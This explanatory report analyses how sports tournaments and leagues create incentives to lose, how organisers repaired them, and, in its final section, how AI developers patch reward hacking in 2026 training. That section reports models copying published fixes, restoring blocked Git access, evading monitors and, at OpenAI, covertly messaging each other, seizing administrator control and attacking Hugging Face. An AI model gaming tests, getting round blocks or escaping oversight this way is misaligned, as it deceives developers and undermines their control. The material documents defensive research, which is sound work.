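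Mahrez's goal is hard to explain as strategy, because Algeria was already through and stood to get a harder opponent. A player with a clear chance may just take it, and Algerians had waited 44 years for revenge on Austria. So the incentive did not fully determine how the teams played, though it probably explains the passing. Starting the group's other match at the same time could not prevent that, because the result that mattered to both teams was Iran's, which was already known.

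### Barbados against Grenada, 1994

Barbados's own goal made sense only because every match in the qualifying group had to have a winner. A draw therefore led to extra time, where a sudden-death goal counted double.

Barbados had lost 1–0 to Puerto Rico, and Grenada had beaten Puerto Rico with a sudden-death goal, which counted as a 2–0 win. If Barbados beat Grenada by one goal, all three teams would have one win, and Grenada would advance with a goal difference of +1 to Barbados's 0. If Barbados won by two, it would advance with +1 to Grenada's 0.

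Barbados led 2–1 with three minutes left. At a typical rate of 2.5 goals a match, a team has about a 4% chance of scoring in three minutes and about a 28% chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. Levelling the match on purpose therefore made Barbados roughly seven times as likely to get the two-goal win. It risked nothing, because a one-goal win would have eliminated it anyway.

After the own goal, Grenada would advance with either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat, so for the last few minutes its players tried to score at either end and Barbados had to defend both goals. Barbados held out and scored in extra time.

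Dropping the double-value goal was enough to remove this exploit. An ordinary sudden-death goal gives a winning margin of one, so a team that leads by one gains nothing by levelling the score. But large margins still had value. If a competition plays extra time to the end and ranks teams by margin, a team with a narrow lead might try to level the match so that it can win by more, as the Philippines did in basketball in 2014.

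### Women's doubles badminton, 2012

At the London Olympics, the women's doubles began with four groups of four pairs, and the top two in each group reached the quarter-finals. The organisers had fixed the bracket in advance. The winner of Group A and the runner-up of Group D were in the same half, so they could meet in a semi-final, while the runner-up of Group A was in the other half.

Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, among the favourites, unexpectedly lost a match and finished second in Group D. In Group A, another strong Chinese pair, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, still had to play a South Korean pair for first place. Both pairs had already qualified for the knockout stage, and the loser would avoid Tian and Zhao until the final.

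Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of beating Tian and Zhao and an 80% chance of beating anyone else, and that Tian and Zhao beat everyone else 80% of the time. The pair then reaches the final 45% of the time if it wins Group A and 64% of the time if it finishes second. Finishing second also raises its chance of winning gold from 36% to 39%. China had another reason to prefer second place, because its two pairs could win gold and silver only if they were in opposite halves of the draw.

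Both pairs in the Group A match tried to lose, and the Chinese pair, Wang and Yu, succeeded. This gave pairs in Group C a reason to lose too, because the group's winner would now face Wang and Yu in the quarter-finals. A South Korean and an Indonesian pair then tried to lose to each other. Officials disqualified all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match", the offence that Csató (2024) cites in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*.

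A similar case had occurred in football in 1998, when Thailand and Indonesia met in a South-East Asian championship with both already in the semi-finals. The winner would have to travel to another city to play the host, Vietnam, while the loser could stay and play Singapore. An Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined both teams and banned the player from international football for life, although it had not punished Barbados four years earlier.

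The disqualifications in London did not change the bracket's incentive to lose. For the 2016 Games, the Badminton World Federation kept fixed places for group winners but drew lots after the group stage to place the runners-up. A pair playing its last group match could no longer predict which half of the bracket a runner-up would land in.

The redraw reduces the reward for losing but does not always remove it. Suppose the draw can send a runner-up to face the winner of any other group. Under the same assumptions as before, the pair from Group A reaches the final about 52% of the time if it wins the group and 58% if it comes second. Losing therefore raises its chance of reaching the final by about 6 percentage points instead of 19. It still gains because two runners-up cannot meet in the quarter-finals, so a pair that comes second avoids Tian and Zhao in that round. But group winners tend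 to be better than runners-up, and if the pair's chance of beating other group winners is 70% instead of 80%, the gain disappears.

### Why group stages are hard to fix

A league that only awards a prize to the team that finishes first gives no team a reason to lose. Such a reason can arise when two or more teams advance from a group. In *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, Pauly (2014) studied competitions in which the top two teams from each qualifying group advance to a final stage. He proved that, under reasonable conditions, no such format can rule out strategic losing. Schneider and colleagues explain that the group stage causes the problem and that no change to the final stage can fix it.

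In a group of four where a win earns three points and the top two advance, a strong team can have six points before its last match and be sure of advancing. Its last opponent is weak but has four points. Another strong team has one point and will probably beat the bottom team. If the leader wins comfortably, the second strong team can overtake the weak one on goal difference and advance. If the leader loses, the weak team advances instead. The leader may well prefer to lose, to keep the other strong team out of the next round. Drawing the next round's matches at random would not remove this incentive, because losing changes which teams are in the draw.

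Seeding, which sorts qualified teams into pots so that strong ones do not meet too early, can also reward losing. In *A paradox of tournament seeding*, Csató (2022) altered a few results from the 2018 World Cup qualifiers so that Uruguay became the highest-ranked team in the third pot. If Uruguay had then lost to Paraguay, it would still have qualified, but higher-ranked Peru would have missed out, so Uruguay would have moved up to the second pot. Seven of the eight teams in that pot reached the knockout rounds in 2018, compared with two from the third.

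Csató proposes that a team inherit the highest ranking among the teams that finished below it in its qualifying group. Uruguay would then benefit from finishing above Peru, whether or not Peru qualified.

Vong proved in 2017 that when organisers fix the knockout bracket in advance, they can prevent strategic losing entirely only by letting a single team advance from each group, so that a team that gives up first place is eliminated. Few organisers accept this rule, because one bad result can eliminate a favourite and many late matches would have nothing at stake.

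A different problem arises when the same teams can qualify through more than one competition. In *Winning by Losing*, Dagaev and Sonin (2018) proved that systems of leagues and knockout cups with separate prizes generally give some team a reason to lose in some situation. According to VoxEU's *World Cup football and game theory*, this happens because places that a team does not need pass to other teams.

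Before 2015, for example, a national cup winner earned a place in the Europa League, European football's second-tier club competition. If the winner also qualified for the top-tier Champions League through its domestic league, its Europa League place went to the beaten cup finalist. Suppose the beaten finalist is in mid-table and plays the cup winner on the last day of the league season, when the cup winner needs a victory to reach the Champions League. The beaten finalist should lose, because if it wins, the cup winner keeps the Europa League place and the finalist doesn't qualify for either competition.

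UEFA, European football's governing body, changed that rule from the 2015–16 season. Csató then found the same kind of flaw in three seasons of Champions League qualification.

### When two entrants fix their match

In 1982 both teams benefited from the result. Altman and Kleinberg proved in 2010 that no format can make such arrangements pointless if it always gives the title to an entrant who beats everyone else. Schneider and colleagues worked out how large the gain from fixing a match must be.

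Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three players' chances of winning the title add up to 100%, so some pair has a joint chance of at most two-thirds. Any pair can make one of its members unbeaten by reversing the result of their match. For instance, if C loses to A on purpose, A has beaten everyone and must win the title. Whatever the rule, some pair can therefore raise its joint chance by at least a third, to 100%.

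A knockout with a random bracket limits the gain from match-fixing as well as any rule can. Schneider and colleagues proved that, for any number of entrants, two players who fix their match can raise their joint chance of winning the title by at most a third, or about 33 percentage points. A league that gives the title to the player with the most wins can do much worse. If five players have two wins each and draw lots for the title, any two of them have a joint chance of 40%. If one of the two loses to the other on purpose, the other gets a third win and the title for certain. With 101 players level on wins, the pair's chance rises from 2% to 100%.

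The bracket must also stay secret for as long as possible. Suppose three players all know that B and C play first and that the winner plays A. B would beat C and then lose to A, so neither B nor C would win the title. If B instead lets C win, C beats A and takes the title. This raises B and C's joint chance of winning the title from 0 to 100%, three times the gain under a random bracket. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the bracket late, which would suit events that finish in a day, such as Olympic taekwondo. Late publication would inconvenience fans and could hurt ticket sales.

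A gain of a third is still large when the prize is an Olympic gold medal, so even the best format also needs penalties. The calculation also leaves out gambling, which can make fixing a match profitable under any format.

### A UEFA rule under which winning could eliminate a team

UEFA has often compared runners-up from different groups to decide which advance. When groups differ in size, a runner-up in a larger group has played more matches, usually against a weaker bottom team. UEFA therefore ignored results against the last-placed team. Csató showed that a team could then improve its record in this comparison by losing or drawing, because the result could change which of its opponents finished last.

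In the qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup, the best eight of the nine runners-up went to the play-offs. With two rounds left, one possible set of results would have made a draw with Luxembourg better for Bulgaria than a win.

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's points in the group | 18 | 16 |
| Last-placed team | Luxembourg | Belarus |
| Points Bulgaria took from that team | 6 | 3 |
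| Points that count | 12 | 13 |
| Place among the nine runners-up | 9th, eliminated | 5th, in the play-offs |

If Bulgaria conceded a goal, Luxembourg would move off the bottom of the group. Bulgaria's win and draw against Luxembourg would then count instead of its win and defeat against Belarus. This never happened, and it would have required some very unlikely results, including a 7–0 win for Belarus over the Netherlands. But the flaw affected nine qualifying competitions for World Cups and European Championships between 1996 and 2018.

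Greece and Iceland came close to exploiting it together in 2016, in the last match of their qualifying group for the European under-17 championship, which Csató analysed. Seven of the eight runners-up would advance, and Poland had the weakest record so far, with one point, one goal scored and two conceded.

If Greece won, Iceland would finish last and the victory would not count. That would leave Greece with a 1–0 defeat by France and a 0–0 draw with Austria, a worse record than Poland's because Greece had scored no goals in those matches. Iceland would have the same problem if it won. But if Greece and Iceland drew 2–2 and Austria lost to France, Austria would finish last. The draw would then count, and whichever of the two teams came second would finish ahead of Poland on goals scored.

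Neither team could qualify by winning, so a draw with at least two goals each was the best result for both. Yellow and red cards would then decide which of them finished second, so each team would have had more reason to provoke a foul than to score a winning goal. Iceland won the match 1–0, but Austria beat France, which eliminated both Iceland and its opponent.

Csató proposed two repairs. If all groups are the same size, UEFA can count every match. If group sizes differ, it can ignore the match against the team from the weakest pot in the draw. If that team finishes second, UEFA ignores its match against the team from the next-weakest pot. The organisers know the pots before anyone plays, so no result can change which matches count. In the 2018 qualifiers this would have changed little, since only two of the nine teams from the weakest pot avoided last place.

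UEFA adopted the simpler repair, counting all matches, in the second round of its under-17 qualifiers from the 2020 edition. It had declined to do so for the 2018 World Cup, even though late entries by Gibraltar and Kosovo had made all nine groups equal in size. UEFA said it kept the old rule to reduce any imbalance the late entries had caused. That concern was reasonable, but the fixed-pot rule would also have addressed it, without giving teams a reason to draw or lose.

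In the qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, every runner-up went to the play-offs, so the comparison between runners-up could no longer eliminate one. But UEFA created a new reason to lose by giving two more play-off places to the highest-ranked group winners from the Nations League, a separate competition, that had not finished in the top two of their qualifying groups. Albania was low in this ranking and needed teams above it, including Hungary from its own qualifying group, to qualify by other means. Csató (2022) explains in *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* that a sensible plan for Albania was to lose both matches to Hungary and try to win all the others.

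### Measuring the size of the problem

Researchers use simulations to estimate how often a team would gain by losing, since a proof that it could happen doesn't show this. They rate each team from its past results, convert the ratings into expected goals and simulate the competition millions of times. After each run, they make one result worse for a team and check whether that team ends up better off.

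Csató simulated the 2022 qualifiers ten million times, making teams lose heavily to opponents above them on the Nations League list. In about 1.4% of runs, some team would have gained by losing. Most of these cases involved Slovenia and Hungary, and when those two were in the same group, the chance of such a case was about 8%.

Csató then added 14 pairs of teams to the list of pairs that the draw had to put in separate groups. Teams in different groups cannot lose to each other, so the chance of gaining from a loss fell below 0.013%. UEFA already kept some teams apart for political and other reasons, so the change would have required no new kind of rule. Most teams' chances of reaching the World Cup changed by less than half a percentage point.

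The same approach was much less effective for the World Cup itself. From 1998 to 2022, FIFA paired its eight groups, and each group's winner played the runner-up of the other group in the pair. The two groups finished at different times, so teams in the later one knew whom they would play if they finished first or second. For each pair, Csató calculated how often the later group's winner would have preferred to finish second and could have done so by conceding up to five extra goals in its last match.

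| Arrangement of the 2022 groups | Chance of a reason to lose, per pair of groups | Weighted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of groups and matches | 26.0% | 28.4 |
| Actual arrangement | 25.6% | 25.5 |
| Best order within each pair, same match schedule in every group | 23.9% | 22.0 |
| Best pairing, order and match schedule | 23.2% | 19.8 |

With four pairs of groups, a chance of about 25% per pair means roughly one such opportunity per tournament. Even the best arrangement would have reduced that chance by less than three percentage points. The last column gives more weight to cases where the team would avoid a much stronger opponent or need to concede only one or two goals. That measure fell by 30%, so better scheduling removes some of the strongest temptations. But most teams would not take these opportunities. The model also covers only the next round, while a real team might accept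 a harder match in that round to avoid the favourites later.

Csató concludes that larger changes are necessary but does not simulate them. A redraw after the group stage looks promising on the ratings used in the study. A team would want to finish second only if the other groups' runners-up were stronger, on average, than their winners. If the two highest-rated teams had advanced from every group in 2022, they would have had to finish in reverse order in at least three of the seven other groups to create this incentive. With a fixed bracket, one upset can be enough. Fewer than three upsets could also be enough with a redraw if a very weak team won a group ahead of a favourite.

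Tournaments could also let the best group winners choose their opponents. A team would have a strong reason to finish high, because it could pick the weakest available runner-up regardless of results in the other groups. Guyon, who proposed a version of this in 2022, acknowledged that it would either lengthen the World Cup or require further restrictions that make it less fair. Teams that play last would also gain an advantage, since they would know more about the choices on offer.

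Stronka instead simulated two changes to the group stage, using groups of three, and found that both substantially reduced the risk of collusion. One chooses later fixtures based on earlier results. The other breaks ties on points with a lottery that favours teams with better goal difference, so no team can be sure that a particular score will be enough to advance.

### Which repairs lasted

The fix after 1994 lasted because the organisers removed the rule that made an own goal valuable, and nothing else in football depended on that rule. UEFA's decision to count every match in the under-17 qualifiers worked for the same reason, since a team can no longer improve its record by choosing who finishes last. Both changes were easy to make, which helps to explain why the organisers accepted them.

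FIFA also still uses simultaneous matches, but they protect less than they did. They work by keeping teams from knowing other results in advance. The expanded World Cup compares third-placed teams across groups, so teams in groups that finish later can again know some of the results that affect them. FIFA could fix this by letting only the top two in each group advance, but twelve groups would then produce 24 teams, an awkward number for a knockout. It could also use eight or sixteen groups of four, but the tournament would then have 32 or 64 teams instead of 48.

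The badminton redraw lies somewhere in between. A pair that loses on purpose may still face the rival it wanted to avoid, so it has less reason to risk disqualification.

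## Punishing teams for lack of effort

Officials disqualified the four badminton pairs in 2012 under an existing rule that required players to use their best efforts. A league can treat tanking the same way, leaving the reward for losing in place and punishing clubs that lose on purpose to get it. How well this works depends on what the league can prove after a game and how large a penalty it is willing to impose.

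### What rules and standards cost

The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the two by timing. The author of a rule decides what it requires before anyone acts. With a standard, an official decides afterwards, case by case. Each is cheap where the other is expensive:

| Task | A rule, such as "fit stars must play in televised games" | A standard, such as "use your best efforts" |
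|---|---|---|
| Writing it | Expensive, because the league must define stars, fitness and exceptions in advance | Cheap |
| Following it | Cheap, because a club can look up what it must do | Expensive, because a club must guess how officials will judge it |
| Enforcing it | Cheap, if the facts are clear | Expensive, because officials must investigate and judge each case |

A rule therefore suits conduct that is common and similar from case to case, since its author works out the answer once and officials apply it many times. A standard suits conduct that is rare or takes many forms. Suppose a rule costs $400,000 to write and $20,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $120,000 to apply in each case. The standard costs less in total if there are three cases or fewer, and the rule costs less if there are four or more.

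People are also more likely to follow a command if they can easily learn what it means before they act. A vague standard may guide them poorly even if officials later apply it well, and written principles for AI models have the same drawback.

Lawyers often object that rules cover too much or too little. Kaplow treats this as a matter of how detailed a law is, which is separate from when someone decides its content. A league could write a very detailed rule, and an official could apply a standard crudely. But rule-makers can only write detailed rules for situations they have thought of, and in February 2026 the Utah Jazz found a situation that the NBA had not anticipated.

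### The fines of February 2026

The NBA adopted its Player Participation Policy in September 2023, partly to discourage deliberate losing. The policy requires clubs to play their stars in all nationally televised and in-season tournament games unless they can show an approved reason. According to ABC News' *NBA says Hawks violated player participation policy by sitting Trae Young*, the league found that Atlanta had broken the policy by sitting Young, who had a sore Achilles tendon, in a tournament game, even though Atlanta won by a point.

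The NBA fined Indiana $100,000 under this policy for holding Pascal Siakam and two other starters out of a game against Utah on 3 February. After a review by an independent physician, the league decided that all three could have played, at least for reduced minutes (Askounis, 2026, *NBA fines Utah Jazz and Indiana Pacers, vows further action*).

In the two games that led to Utah's fine, against Orlando on 7 February and Miami two days later, Lauri Markkanen and Jaren Jackson Jr. played in the first three quarters and sat out the fourth. Utah led Orlando by seven points after three quarters and lost by three. It led Miami by three and won by four. Newsday (2026) described the fourth-quarter benchings as an apparent loophole in the participation policy. The NBA had fined Utah $100,000 the season before for resting Markkanen in several games, so the club knew what the policy covered.

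The league therefore applied its standard and fined Utah $500,000 for "conduct detrimental to the league". It said both players were able to continue and the results were still in doubt. Utah's coach, Will Hardy, replied that the medical staff had limited their minutes. Jackson had a growth on his knee, and the club announced on the day of the fine that he would have surgery. But a limit on minutes doesn't explain why Hardy would use all of them before the fourth quarter of a close game, twice in three days.

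Utah's owner, Ryan Smith, objected that the club was fined even though it had won in Miami. That is a weak defence, because a club that benches its best players lowers its chance of winning, whatever the final score. Punishing only defeats would also let a club escape punishment if it benched its best players and won by luck.

### What winning could cost Utah

Utah owed its 2026 first-round pick to Oklahoma City under a 2021 trade, but could keep it if it fell in the top eight. On the day of the fine, Utah had 18 wins and 37 defeats, the sixth-worst record in the league, according to Deseret News (2026). The lottery then drew only the first four picks, so Utah's chance of keeping its pick depended heavily on its final record:

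| Utah's final record | Chance of keeping the pick |
|---|---|
| Fourth-worst or lower | 100% |
| Fifth-worst | 99% |
| Sixth-worst | 96% |
| Seventh-worst | 86% |
| Eighth-worst | 61% |
| Ninth-worst | 20% |
| Tenth-worst | 14% |

A few extra wins could therefore do a team a lot of harm. Rising from eighth-worst to ninth-worst would have lowered the chance by about 40 percentage points, whereas for most clubs outside the playoff race, rising one place would have lowered their chance at the first pick by only a point or two.

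If a top-eight pick was worth $25 million to Utah, half the earlier figure for a first pick, finishing sixth-worst instead of ninth-worst would have been worth about $19 million, or 38 times the fine. One defeat in February would rarely make that much difference, so the fine may well have exceeded what Utah gained from benching two players in two games. But a club that tanks for months can collect the whole gain while paying fines only for the games in which the league acts.

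At least one team seems to have weighed the fine against the gain. According to Awful Announcing, former NBA executive Bobby Marks heard from a team that would happily pay any fine for a top pick. Another analyst, Kendrick Perkins, wanted fines of $5 million, which would still have been only about a quarter of Utah's possible gain.

The fines did not visibly change either club's season. Both clubs were among the five that lost so heavily after the All-Star break, which began within days of the announcement, and Utah kept its pick. Jackson's surgery explains some of Utah's defeats, and nobody knows how the clubs would have played without the fines.

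### Melbourne's 2009 season

The Australian Football League (AFL) made a much more thorough attempt to prove tanking. Its draft gave clubs with very poor records an extra pick, called a priority pick, which came before the first round if a club had won no more than four games in each of two successive seasons. Melbourne won three games in 2008 and had won three after 15 rounds of the 2009 season. With seven games left, it would lose the pick before the first round if it reached five wins that season.

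According to AFL records, Melbourne made seven changes to its team for round 17, two of them on the day of the game, and rotated players 67 times, compared with an average of 85. It lost to Sydney by 18 points. The following week, against Richmond, Melbourne played a ruckman (a tall player who contests the ball at restarts) at full-back and two regular defenders in attack. It still lost by only four points, to a goal that Richmond kicked after the final siren. It won only once more that season, finished last and took the first two players in the draft.

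The AFL's chief executive, Andrew Demetriou, denied for years that clubs tanked. The league opened a full investigation only in July 2012, after a former Melbourne player, Brock McLean, said on television that the club had "definitely" tanked. Over more than six months, investigators interviewed 58 people, searched the club's computers and email, and gathered 800 pages of evidence. Their main discovery was that the football operations manager, Chris Connolly, had told staff at a meeting in 2009 to think about the priority pick.

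| Allegation | What the AFL found |
|---|---|
| The board or executives ordered the team to lose | No such order |
| The club, coach and players set out to lose | They did not |
| Connolly's comments in the meeting harmed the league's interests | Proved, and he accepted the charge |
| The coach, Dean Bailey, planned games in response to those comments | Proved, and he accepted the charge |

The league suspended Connolly for about 11 months and Bailey for the first 16 rounds of the 2013 season. It also fined Melbourne A$500,000, the third-largest fine in the league's history, as AFL's *What the Demons have been found guilty of* (2013) reported. It did not take away any of the club's draft picks, because it found that the board and the chief executive had not known about Connolly's instruction. Connolly said he had been joking, but the people in the room had taken him seriously and acted on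 what he said.

Which charges were proved depended on a narrow definition of tanking. Gillon McLachlan, who announced the result, said the AFL's rule on effort concerned whether a team tried to win on match day. Bailey had rested players and moved others out of position before the games, under pressure and in fear for his job, and everyone then tried to win. The AFL therefore found no tanking, but punished Bailey under a broader standard that bans conduct "prejudicial to the interests of the AFL". The same reasoning would clear the Dallas players of 2023, but it would also clear any club that tried to lose only through its team selection.

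The Roar's *Commonsense required when sanctioning AFL clubs* (2013) accused the league of falling back on a catch-all charge because it would neither convict Melbourne of tanking nor acquit it. Interviews from the investigation that became public in 2019 make the league's decision not to convict look lenient. Bailey had told investigators he felt he would be sacked if the team won those games, SEN (2019) reported, and there were also allegations that players had faked injuries. According to SBS's *Bailey told us to toe line in AFL*, McLean said Bailey told worried players who approached him during the season to toe the line.

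The AFL changed the incentive before it punished anyone. In February 2012 it stopped awarding priority picks automatically and gave its governing commission discretion over them, guided by several measures that include injuries and success in the finals. A club could no longer identify the single win that would deprive it of a pick. The league had in effect replaced a rule with a standard for awarding picks too. This standard has an advantage over one for effort, because officials can judge that a club is weak without deciding whether anyone meant to lose.

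### The NBA's new disciplinary powers

In May 2026, the NBA's owners approved new lottery odds and let the league office impose stronger penalties. The office can now reduce a club's lottery odds, change its position in the draft, or impose fines of up to $10 million, according to theScore's *NBA approves lottery reform, anti-tanking measures* (2026). Shortly before the vote, The Athletic reported that the proposal would also let the commissioner suspend team officials and make clubs forfeit or transfer picks (cited in Polacek, 2026, *New NBA Rumors Reveal Punishments in Anti-Tanking Rules*).

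Silver said in an interview that the league could act "where there's a sense that teams aren't going all out to win" (Front Office Sports, *Adam Silver Says He Could Further Punish Tanking Teams in New Lottery*, 2026). That is a low threshold for penalties that could be far harsher than Utah's fine.

Draft penalties make sense because they take away what the club was trying to gain. Taking one lottery ball from a club with three would lower its chance of the first pick by about a third, a loss of roughly $1.3 million if that pick is worth $50 million. Moving a club from second to tenth in the draft would cost it much more.

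Even so, a penalty deters a club only if it expects the league to impose it. A club in Utah's position in 2026 would have a 96% chance of keeping its pick if it tanked and a 20% chance if it tried to win. If the only punishment is to forfeit the pick, tanking is still the better choice unless the club thinks it has at least a 79% chance of being caught, because it would probably lose the pick even if it tried to win. A single $10 million fine would not be enough either, since the gain from tanking was about $19 million. The league would have to combine penalties or take other picks as well.

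The NBA will impose heavy penalties when it is confident of its evidence. In September 2026 it fined the Los Angeles Clippers $30 million and took away five first-round picks for evading the limit on player salaries, according to ABC11's *NBA announces fines, punishments for LA Clippers* (2026). The fine was 60 times Utah's and followed an investigation of nearly a year. Lack of effort is usually harder to prove because a coach's reasons for a substitution, unlike payments, usually leave no record.

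### Whether a league can prove intent

*Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* rejects explicit punishment as impractical because a league cannot reliably prove intent. It also warns that penalties may fall on teams that are simply weak, and that uneven enforcement would look bad.

The Indiana case supports much of this. The club's coach, Rick Carlisle, said that Aaron Nesmith, one of the three players, had been injured the night before and could not hold the ball. He complained that the league's doctors had not examined Nesmith and that investigators had declined to speak to the club's doctors or players. The NBA called his account inaccurate. According to a later report in Newsday (2026), it replied that an independent physician had led the review, that the league had interviewed the club's head of sports medicine, and that Indiana itself had said an interview with a team doctor was unnecessary.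 The outcome depended on a medical judgement about a player whom the club knew far better than the league did, even though the participation policy looks like a precise rule.

Enforcement was also uneven. Deseret News pointed out that many clubs, including Utah, had kept healthy players out of entire games. Utah received the larger fine for a milder version of this tactic, perhaps because two absences in close fourth quarters were easy to see.

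As tanking becomes rarer, a larger share of the clubs punished for it will be innocent. Suppose investigators catch 80% of clubs that tank but wrongly accuse 20% of those that don't. If five of ten weak clubs are tanking, the league will on average punish four guilty clubs and one innocent one. If only one is tanking, it will on average punish more than two innocent clubs for every guilty one. So if the new lottery odds reduce tanking as intended, the league should demand stronger evidence before it takes away a club's odds.

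A league can avoid part of the problem by punishing conduct without proving its purpose. The NBA's case against Utah depended on whether the players were fit and whether the games were close, and the AFL's depended on what Connolly said and what Bailey then did. Neither league had to prove that anyone wanted to lose a particular game. The disadvantage is that a team can do the same things for innocent reasons.

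Standards also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. No rule prohibited benching stars in the fourth quarter, and if one were written now, the next club might bench them in the third. The NBA could respond to Utah within three days of the second game, without a vote or a new definition. Its decision also gave other clubs a definite example of what "detrimental" means, so a standard can become clearer with use.

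The cases support using standards to punish conduct as open as Utah's, where the facts are public and hard to explain innocently. They give little reason to expect that fines will stop a club that could gain millions of dollars by losing covertly. The AFL interviewed 58 people to establish what a Melbourne manager had said in a meeting, and announced the result more than three years after the draft.

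The new lottery may produce even harder cases. Ziller expects some clubs to drop out of the play-in race on purpose and asks how anyone would tell. Such a club might need to lose only a game or two in April, when half the league has injured players. Bennett (2026) observed in *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league* that it was too early in November 2026 to say whether any club planned to give up.

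## How AI developers patch gamed rewards and tests

A league that suspects tanking has to judge what a club intended, and its clubs usually have to approve any rule change. When a model games a test during training, the AI developer can read a record of what the model did, change the test and continue training, without having to judge intent or get approval. Several developers have published accounts of doing this in 2026, mostly about training models to fix software.

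### The repair cycle

In a typical training task, the developer takes a real bug from a public software project, restores the code to its state before the fix, and asks the model to repair it. The model gets a reward of 1 if the repaired code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The developer wants a model that can work out a repair, but the tests are only a proxy for that ability because they check only whether the finished code behaves correctly.

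*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its own models, describes how such a task goes wrong and how the company repairs it:

1. A model finds an unintended way to score. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing code, it installed a newer release of pytest and read the published fix.
2. Reviewers notice. Xiaomi regularly audits records of the model's reasoning and actions.
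3. The developer changes the test, the reward or the environment. Xiaomi deleted leftover files that gave away solutions, removed the project's later history and restricted access to the network.
4. Training resumes, and the audits continue in case the model finds another route.

Xiaomi also looked for exploits before its main training run. It had a separate "hack agent" attack the training tasks, starting with known tricks and then searching for new ones. The agent found many exploits that the company's clean-up had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. The company repeated this process until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any task.

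During training, an AI grader compared attempts at many of the coding tasks and set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, two of them by copying a published fix. Without the grader's correction, the average is 0.5 and each copied solution scores 0.5 above it, so the model learns to copy more often. With the correction, the average falls to 0.375. Each copied solution now scores 0.375 below the average and each honest one 0.625 above it, so training discourages copying and reinforces honest repairs more strongly.

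Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout Xiaomi's final run. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been nearly 500 confirmed hacks per step. Those attempts received no reward, but a hack that the grader missed would have received the full reward.

Nobody knows how many hacks reviewers miss. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates it found as lower bounds. The US standards agency, NIST, gives a similar warning about its review tool. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that a monitor reading a model's stated reasoning can miss hacks in the model's code. Penalising visible signs of gaming can also teach a model to hide it, as Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine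 Intelligence Research Institute.

### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues distinguish between a model gaming its training signal and a model breaking the intended limits of its environment, and the two problems need different fixes.

Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins oddly often. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation, which traces the problem to a reward model, a model that scores another model's outputs during training. OpenAI had built it to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train later models, which learned to do the same. Restricting what the models could access would not have helped, because the flaw was in the scoring. A repair has to change the scoring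 and keep the affected outputs out of later training data.

In the pytest case, the flaw was in the environment. The tests correctly rewarded working code, but the model could reach a copy of the answer. NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. A programmer facing a new bug has no published fix to copy. The developer can remove the answer without changing the reward, so this repair is a patch in the strict sense.

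Some software tasks also have flawed rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes tests that check something unrelated to the stated task or require a typo in the output. A reviewer who looks only for leaked answers would miss these flaws.

### What followed when developers closed a loophole

A project's Git history, the record of changes to its code, can contain the fix that a model is supposed to work out. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team first removed the links and labels that led to later versions. As training went on, the model learned to get around this by restoring the link to GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, or by downloading the code again by other means.

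The team kept internet access because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but it blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", which are tools for fetching files. An agent whose command was blocked received a message explaining what it had done wrong. After reading records of the model's work, the team concluded that this second patch had effectively eliminated the hacks. However, the rule would not have blocked the command that installed a newer pytest in Xiaomi's case, because that command contained no repository link.

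In January, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described a fix for models that looked up later changes in Git, and said that repeated checks had found no reward hacking. By October, Xiaomi had reported that MiMo tended to hack in early experiments, and had listed many further exploits. The two reports cover different models, so the January finding may have been correct. But the January account of reward hacking deals only with Git, while the hack agent in the later project searched for any route to the reward.

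Other developers are still fixing the same flaw. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that retrieved a fix from Git history in one case, copied code from a build folder in another, and recovered code from a duplicate directory in a third. The developers deleted all three sources and protected the test files from tampering. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar routine, in which the developers write rules to block the hacks they observe and refine those rules as they detect more.

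A large audit suggests that many loopholes remain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) covers 1,860 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. Researchers asked three frontier models to cheat but did not show them the code that checks the answers. The models found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures are higher than they would be if the models had not been told to cheat. The models often found different exploits for the same task, so closing one may leave others open.

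OpenAI had the most serious failure. For more than two months in 2026, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. Rogero reports that OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the models' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their tests. The patches closed the known vulnerabilities, but training had already been reinforcing the search for exploits for two months.

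A developer can also pause training. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* says that Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from it.

### The case for patching

Patching can work very well against the exploits it targets. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team added to its training an AI judge that removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor that tracked how the model reached its solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the share of tasks the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

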